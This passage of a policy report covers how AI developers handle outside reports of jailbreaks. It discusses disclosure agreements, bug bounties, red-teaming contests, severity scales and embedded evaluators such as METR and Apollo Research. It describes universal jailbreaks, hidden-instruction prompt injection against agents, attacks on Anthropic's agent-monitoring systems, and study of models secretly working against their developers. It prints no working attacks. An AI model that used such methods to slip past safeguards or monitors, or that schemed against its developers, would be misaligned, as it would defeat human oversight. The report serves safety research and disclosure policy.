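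All this depends on companies agreeing to take part. Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that the paper also urges governments buying AI to favour systems that outsiders have tested. That would give developers a commercial reason to allow such testing.

### What 264 companies accept

For *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) searched for the disclosure policies of 264 companies from the market-research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. They found no reporting channel at 36% of the companies, while 40% offered rewards for valid reports, known as bug bounties. Only 18% mentioned AI-specific risks.

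The 36% figure makes the leading developers look worse than they are, because the sample includes many companies that only build software around AI. Just 8% of companies that provide models had no channel, and 48% mentioned AI vulnerabilities or products. The share with no channel was 68% among data-science platforms, though many of those products are also harder for attackers to reach.

A channel for reporting security flaws may not accept jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues report acceptance rates of 27% for jailbreaks, 45% for harmful outputs, 71% for hidden instructions that hijack a model and 90% for theft of the model itself. Companies were thus most willing to accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security problems. However, most of the cases the researchers examined in a public database of AI incidents concerned harmful content.

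Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% also included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. But a safe harbour helps someone who has found a jailbreak only if it covers jailbreaks.

### The case against non-disclosure agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that, as of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. They object that there are too few channels, that the main ones impose broad non-disclosure agreements, and that companies grade the flaws in their own products.

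The terms they describe differ greatly between programmes, even at the same company.

| Programme | Who can report | Publishing a finding | Telling other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bounty for biological and similar weapons | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Only with OpenAI's consent | Unclear |
| Anthropic's bounty for the same risks | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
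| Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone, without an NDA or payment | Allowed once the timing is agreed | Allowed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the cyber programme because of outside pressure, after the government forced Fable 5 offline. Another possible reason is that instructions for a weapon stay dangerous after a company fixes the jailbreak that produced them. This is a good reason to keep the model's answers secret, but it doesn't explain why a researcher is never allowed to say that a jailbreak existed and the company fixed it.

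Anthropic has accepted looser terms elsewhere. In May 2026 it let partners who were using its Mythos models to find software flaws share their findings, despite their NDAs. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that this allowed JPMorganChase to warn smaller banks formally for the first time. Anthropic's policy for conventional security flaws in its own systems also supports researchers' right to publish, but they must first wait for the company's written confirmation.

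Other developers offered less. Google told people to use the feedback tools in its products. It said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so a disclosure programme was not the right solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the tools, which included a thumbs-down button that gave no acknowledgement and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither had a place to describe how a jailbreak worked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that fixes need not take so long, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

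Both sides have some evidence. Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique within weeks, but the UK institute did not expect OpenAI's fixes to GPT-5.6 to stop similar jailbreaks. Companies can often block a particular jailbreak quickly without fixing the underlying weakness. Google's warning about the limits of fixes is therefore fair, but it is a poor reason not to accept reports, because a developer that faces years of work on a problem needs more examples of it.

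SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, gave an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step help with a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that developers may ignore such reports because they fear a written record would help someone sue them later. That is plausible, but reports would also go unanswered if too few staff were handling them.

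Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that companies grade flaws using rubrics that outsiders can't see, and that companies have a reason to call a flaw minor. Finders have the opposite bias, because a high rating earns them reputation and often money. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals, which would help with either bias.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are not neutral observers, since both would benefit from more open channels and more demand for testing. Barton-Cooper has found serious universal jailbreaks in several companies' models and works at the training programme MATS, though he wrote in a personal capacity. Gleave runs FAR.AI, the nonprofit that worked on *STACK* and tests models for OpenAI and governments. Their work gives them first-hand knowledge of how companies respond. Anyone can check the terms they quote against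 the companies' own pages, but their account of how often companies dispute a flaw's severity is harder to check, partly because of the NDAs.

### Anthropic's severity scale

A shared scale would make disputes over severity easier to settle. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of one, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
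- **Breadth** is the range of targets and kinds of attack on which the same technique works.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little work and skill it takes to turn the technique into a real attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no fix in prospect, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

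Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been serious, because no other tool could. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour from a model would score zero.

Measuring harm against what attackers can already do is sensible, but it also makes Anthropic's defense in the Fable 5 dispute part of the scale. The company had shown that weaker models could find the same flaws as Amazon's researchers. The approach also makes each company's score depend on its competitors. If several developers release capable models with poor safeguards, a jailbreak of the next model adds less to what attackers can do and gets a lower score, even though the overall danger has grown.

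A public technique gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. The low score reflects the immediate risk, but a company could cite it as a reason not to hurry, and someone else may find the technique in the meantime.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a jailbreak rating modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its rating considers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's scale. The proposal partly meets Barton-Cooper and Gleave's call for a common standard, but they wanted one that also covered other catastrophic risks and was not controlled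 by a single company. A rating from an industry body may meet the second condition but still leave companies grading themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum also runs a channel through which its members can share information, including jailbreaks (*FMF Information Sharing*). Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much members use it, since outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a report to one company reaches the rest.

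### FLARE-AI and the CERT Coordination Center

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released on 1 July 2026, is an attempt to build part of what the 2025 paper proposed. Its designers first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three let people report anonymously, and the forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

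The designers consulted 49 experts. Those who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. Developers said, for example, that they need to know which version of a model someone used and whether it was on a website or inside another company's product. *FLARE-AI* describes the compromise, a form with six required fields that asks further questions only where they apply. The tool turns the answers into a standard machine-readable report and suggests who should receive it. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the tool directs the person to the proper authorities instead of accepting the material.

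One recipient is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. It contacts the affected companies, arranges for the flaw to stay secret while they work on a fix, and then publishes an advisory. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI can pass reports to the center's system. Specialists there review each report and, if it warrants action, look for other products with the same weakness. They can also give the flaw a public identification number, as they do for software flaws.

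FLARE-AI was still a demonstration at its launch and could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Zhu and colleagues were working with other organisations to connect them. Even a complete version could not make a developer reply to a report or fix the flaw. But a company would find it harder to ignore a report that its competitors and a respected coordinator had also received.

### Secrecy and publication

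Someone who publishes a working jailbreak gives it to every attacker who reads about it, and the developer may need days or weeks to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. But if the finder tells only the developer, the developer may do nothing, other companies with the same flaw may never hear of it, and customers can't judge how safe the product is.

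How much secrecy protects people depends on how likely someone else is to find the flaw. If that chance is q each month, and stays the same, the probability that someone else has found it after n months is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 10%, the probability is 27% after three months and 72% after a year. A short period of secrecy therefore gives the developer time to fix the flaw at modest risk, but secrecy without a deadline protects people less and less the longer the flaw goes unfixed.

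Nobody knows the value of q for jailbreaks. Few of the flaws in Google's browser had a second finder, which suggests that q is low. But an attacker can use any jailbreak that works, not only the one already found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them combined simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. For models like those, keeping one jailbreak secret or blocking only that one achieves little. Secrecy matters more for a model whose safeguards take experts many hours to break.

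Software companies mostly settled this conflict with deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced in November that the company would shorten the period before it discloses flaws it has found in other people's software, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The terms of its own weapons bounty, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, require testers to stay silent even after a fix. Software flaws and jailbreaks are different problems, but a company that expects others to fix serious flaws within a month should be able to set a date after which its own testers can speak.

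Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA. It would keep prompts and harmful answers secret, but would let researchers tell governments and other affected developers immediately, and describe their work publicly in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Such an NDA would preserve most of the protection that secrecy offers, since an attacker gains little from learning that someone once broke a particular model.

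Independent evaluators have begun to set their own rules. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises developers advance notice of the most severe weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks, while protecting the group's freedom to publish its research. It treats most other problems with a model's behaviour separately, because delaying publication makes sense only when an attacker could exploit the flaw and the developer could fix it.

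The hardest cases are flaws that nobody knows how to fix, because a deadline can't produce a fix. Publishing how to exploit them when the deadline expires would mainly help attackers, but permanent silence would leave customers and governments relying on a safeguard that its developer knows is broken. Finders could publish the flaw's existence and severity without the method. Open-weight models need the same treatment even when a fix exists, because a developer can repair the next release but not the copies people have already downloaded.

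## Paying for and organising adversarial review

A reporting channel helps only after someone has found a flaw, and somebody has to pay for the search. Companies, governments and philanthropists pay for it mainly by offering bounties, running contests, funding researchers and training programmes, employing government testers, and letting outside assessors work inside a company.

| Way of paying | Access | Skill | Independence | Right to publish | Cost | Fixes |
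|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounties | Mostly black-box | Anyone, or vetted applicants | Company usually judges the reports | Often needs the company's consent | Low, as failed searches earn nothing | Likely if the flaw fits the rules |
| Contests | Mostly black-box | Very mixed | Depends on sponsors and judges | Organisers decide | Cents per attempt | Uncertain |
| Grants and training | White-box on open models | Specialists, or beginners with mentors | Usually high | Full | Salaries, whatever the result | Authors may ignore the finding |
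| Government testers | Black-box, often with inside information | High | No product to sell, but political pressure | Details usually stay private | Permanent staff | Companies block specific jailbreaks |
| Embedded assessors | Widest | High, but few people | Company controls access | Company can redact | Salaries, often from donors | Few results so far |

### Bounties

Bounties look cheap because a company pays only when someone finds a flaw. The best evidence comes from web browsers. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013), by Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner, covers the programmes for Chrome and Firefox. Over three years, Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 flaws in Firefox. Each programme cost roughly as much as one more security engineer and accounted for about a quarter of the flaws that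 the company fixed and announced.

Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 per flaw. Google paid about $1,160 on average but offered far more for the best reports, and learned of over twice as many flaws for the same money. The chance of a large reward may attract people, though Google's Chrome browser may also have had more flaws to find.

The sums look different to the person doing the searching. If the reward is B, the chance of success is p and the search takes h hours, the expected pay per hour is

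pB / h

Someone who spends 20 hours on a 1% chance of winning a $15,000 reward earns $7.50 an hour on average. As a defence improves, success becomes less likely and takes more hours, so the company has to raise the reward to keep the same people interested. In Anthropic's public test of its Constitutional Classifiers, the prizes came to about $15 per hour participants spent. Many people jailbreak models for fun, but a company that relies on them will mostly learn about the flaws they enjoy looking for.

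Prize money is also only part of the cost. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), they submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 from a pool of $10,000, an average of $37 a report. Each report also needed something like a small peer review. If each review took an expert an hour at $50 an hour, reviewing would have cost $10,000, more than the prizes.

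Participants had to show that OLMo systematically failed to behave as documented. Many submitted a single prompt that had produced a bad answer, and the judges rejected these because any language model sometimes fails. To keep participants engaged, the judges added a $50 reward for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic failures. They received so many jailbreaks that they stopped accepting them for the smaller reward after the first day. One security engineer, frustrated first by the rejections and then by the rule change, went on to win $2,350, almost a third of the prize money. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

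Some reports led to changes within the two days. OLMo's documentation seemed to say that the model could give legal advice, and a policy researcher showed that this advice was sometimes wrong or invented. The judges changed the documentation to rule out that use, but the model could still give the same bad advice. While reading the reports, the judges also found that OLMo's safety filter had a more permissive setting than they expected, which made the model easier to jailbreak.

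A bounty directs people towards the flaws the company thought to ask about. Amazon's narrow way round Fable 5's safeguards would not have earned a prize reserved for universal jailbreaks. Non-disclosure terms can also keep the findings from the public. Most research techniques have no bounty because no company depends on them, but a funder could easily offer one whenever researchers release their model.

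### Contests

A contest gets many people to attack the same targets for a short time. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran one against AI agents with simulated tools, such as access to medical records or an online shop. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people on 22 models. Over 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules, and every model failed repeatedly.

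The prize pool was $171,800, or about 10 cents an attempt and $2.80 a success, not counting the cost of running the models and the website. The 62,000 successes include repeated uses of the same flaws, since prizes depended partly on the number of successes and contestants had a reason to reuse whatever worked. One template, with only the harmful task changed, worked in 58% of the scenarios against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Attacks that beat the most robust models also tended to work on the others, which supports the case for sending each report to every developer.

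The contest did show that agents were more vulnerable to instructions hidden in material they read, such as a web page, than to attacks typed directly to them. Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%, so a developer who tested only the chat window would have missed the more successful kind of attack.

A large turnout doesn't guarantee much skill. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 504 registrants, 217 of whom took an active part. About 98% of the active players solved the introductory task, but only about 34% (roughly 74 people) solved the last one. Contests may therefore be most useful for finding talented attackers, whom a company or funder can then hire.

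Organisers can have conflicts of interest. Gray Swan develops defences, so it may gain when other companies' models look weak. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor the 2025 contest, and their models were among the targets. The organisers hid the models' names from contestants, and the UK and US government institutes coordinated the judging. Automated systems judged each attempt first, and experts from the institutes heard appeals. Other organisers could copy these precautions cheaply.

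Contests also produce many working attacks that criminals might want. The organisers turned 4,700 of theirs into a benchmark and planned to keep its leaderboard private, partly to prevent misuse, but their paper prints examples of successful attacks. Reporting success rates and describing each weakness would have supported the same conclusions at less risk, although developers need the attacks themselves to check whether a fix works.

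### Numbers and blind spots

If each tester independently has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, the probability that at least one of n testers finds it is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

For 22 testers this is about 90%. But testers who learned the same methods, or who follow the same instructions, are not independent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the flaw lies in a blind spot they all share, so that none of them can find it. The probability is then

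0.7 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This is 63% for 22 testers and can't exceed 70%, no matter how many more join.

If the same 22 people work as two teams of 11 whose blind spots are unrelated, each team has only a 48% chance of finding the flaw, but the chance that at least one team finds it is 73%. With more people, the two teams could approach 91%.

The 30% figure is invented, and the real one surely varies between techniques, but shared blind spots exist. More automated attacks on Cygnet, for example, would not have revealed how easily people could break it in conversation. Anyone who already pays for one good team will therefore often learn more from a few people with a different background than from enlarging the team.

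### Grants and training programmes

Grants and training programmes can produce skilled attackers and keep them working between targets. MATS pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months, and people it supported helped find several of the flaws in refusal training and unlearning. Philanthropists also support established specialists, such as Florian Tramèr.

These researchers can usually publish whatever they find, and open weights give them white-box access. But they have only a customer's access to safeguards that run on a company's own servers. A grant costs the same whether or not the researcher finds a flaw, so the funder has to judge skill in advance. Past finds are a good guide because a few specialists account for so many of them.

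Mentors may be harder to find than money, since an expert like Carlini can advise only so many students. Some training projects also include company staff, as the MATS project on lie detectors did, so grant-funded work isn't always independent of the industry.

Funding attackers leaves less money for building better defences, and Zhang's count of papers suggests that security research already leans slightly towards attacks. But a serious test takes far less time than the work it tests. Three people who spend six months on a defence put in about 375 working days. The specialists who broke thirteen image defences in 2020 spent about five days on each, or little more than 1% of that. A builder who learns early that an idea fails can also spend the remaining months on a better one. The case for funding an attack is much weaker when everyone already knows that the technique is broken.

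### Government testers

Government testers have permanent jobs, so they can build up experience and compare each model with the last. In 2024 the UK institute and its US counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They tested its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and how well its safeguards worked (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests, which made it less likely that both would miss the same flaw, and they published their methods and findings together.

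The UK institute later got far more inside information about OpenAI's safeguards, but it couldn't confirm that the company's fixes to GPT-5.5 worked. Any agreement to test a model should therefore include a second test of the version customers will use, with enough time before launch to act on the results.

Government testers don't sell defences or depend on a company's money, though they do need its cooperation. They also work for governments with their own interests. The dispute over Fable 5 suggests that a good technical result may not decide what a government does.

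### Assessors inside the companies

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to let outsiders work on their premises.

Anthropic began an arrangement in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the METR team's access as similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

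In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests, and the company Goodfire is examining the internal states of models in training.

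The agreements differ in what the company can withhold.

| Assessor | People and time | What the company may withhold | What the assessor may say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance | What kind of material is missing, and whether the redaction was justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |
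| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions affected the conclusions |

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Anthropic's terms for METR, which list categories including customer data, confidential legal communications and details of how the models are built. Anthropic can't veto publication. OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication and remove confidential information.

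Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

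Much of this work is checking a company's evidence rather than trying to break a defence, but insiders' access helps with both. In an earlier exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Customers could not have tested these systems, and the staff member found several new weaknesses in them.

#### Redactions

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research showed how much a company can withhold. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

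Anthropic had broader rights to redact in this assessment than in the terms it announced that October. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), part of the same project, explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers can therefore learn how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check the reasoning themselves.

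A committee of the UK House of Commons asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing information could help other developers speed up. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day and requested a confidential copy by 11 December.

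Confidential disclosure is a sensible compromise. Anthropic has a good reason to keep its methods from competitors, but that doesn't justify withholding them from a public body that can keep secrets. Transluce has secured a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but still belongs to the organisation Transluce is assessing.

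#### Dependence on the company

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve for evaluators who work in the company's offices and on its computers.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to the industry, has too few staff and has no powers that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks such ties would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority.

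METR's conduct so far partly answers this criticism. It accepted no payment for the assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, and it publicly disagreed with the company. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Gyges's point about power is harder to answer, because a company that dislikes a report can end the arrangement, which gives assessors who hope to stay a reason to avoid confrontation.

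OpenAI keeps more control. It approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the assessors' access isn't comparable to an employee's, but that the two organisations intend to arrange a broader assessment in 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

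Goodfire has a more obvious commercial interest. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work looks more like contract work than outside review. That work may still make models safer, but the public should give it less weight as an independent check.

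Transluce is also working unpaid, with OpenAI covering only computing, equipment and office space. When assessors refuse a company's money, someone else has to pay their salaries. Philanthropists or governments could do so without gaining a stake in the result. This would end the assessors' financial dependence on the company, but the company would still control access.

Some evidence suggests that companies respond to assessors. In May 2026, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its public risk report along lines anticipated in METR's updated review. But correcting a report is easier than delaying a product. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A company could commit in advance to publish its response to each serious finding, with a date for any fix.

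### Rules for publishing defences

Many defences appear in a research paper before anyone relies on them, so conferences and journals have a chance to find flaws early. They could start by requiring authors to test their defences against adaptive attacks. This would have exposed a defence like MetaSecAlign, whose developers relied on static attacks. But the requirement isn't enough by itself, since most of the image defences that specialists broke in 2020 came from papers that already included an adaptive attack.

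Authors could also declare an attack budget, meaning the hours people spent on attacks, the computing they used, the number of attempts they made and the access they assumed. Readers could then tell a defence that survived two days of testing from one that survived two months. Even extensive testing can reveal little if most of the attacks are variations on one kind, as they were in TAR's original tests. Authors should therefore list the kinds of attack they tried and report the result of the most successful one as well as any average.

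A more ambitious rule would require conferences to pay outsiders to attack a defence before accepting the paper. ICLR accepted 13 papers on defences in 2018. Testing each for five days would take 65 working days and cost $65,000 at $1,000 a day, which a funder could afford. Testing all the 50 to 100 papers on defences that a large conference was receiving by 2020 would take up to 500 days, so it makes sense to test only those that reviewers want to accept. AI agents could attack the defences first, since even the agents of early 2025 broke some real defences for a few dollars each.

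If conferences pay these attackers only for successful attacks, the attackers may exaggerate what they find. If conferences pay a flat fee, some attackers will do the minimum. A fee with a bonus for a confirmed flaw would reduce both problems. Conferences could also occasionally give attackers a defence with a flaw the organisers already know about, to see whether they catch it. Authors should be able to reply, because an attack may fall outside the threat model or rely on a mistake in the code.

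A successful attack shouldn't automatically lead to a defence paper's rejection. Zhang argues that defence papers already face a harder standard than attack papers, and automatic rejection would make it harder still. If the idea is still useful, the authors can correct their claim and publish the attack alongside it. The attackers would also get credit, which academics seldom give for breaking a single defence.

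Published attacks on a defence can help criminals, but less so if no product uses the defence yet. Once a company has deployed it, researchers may have to withhold details while the company works on a fix. Testing a defence before publication therefore reduces both the risk of misuse and the number of weak defences that companies adopt.
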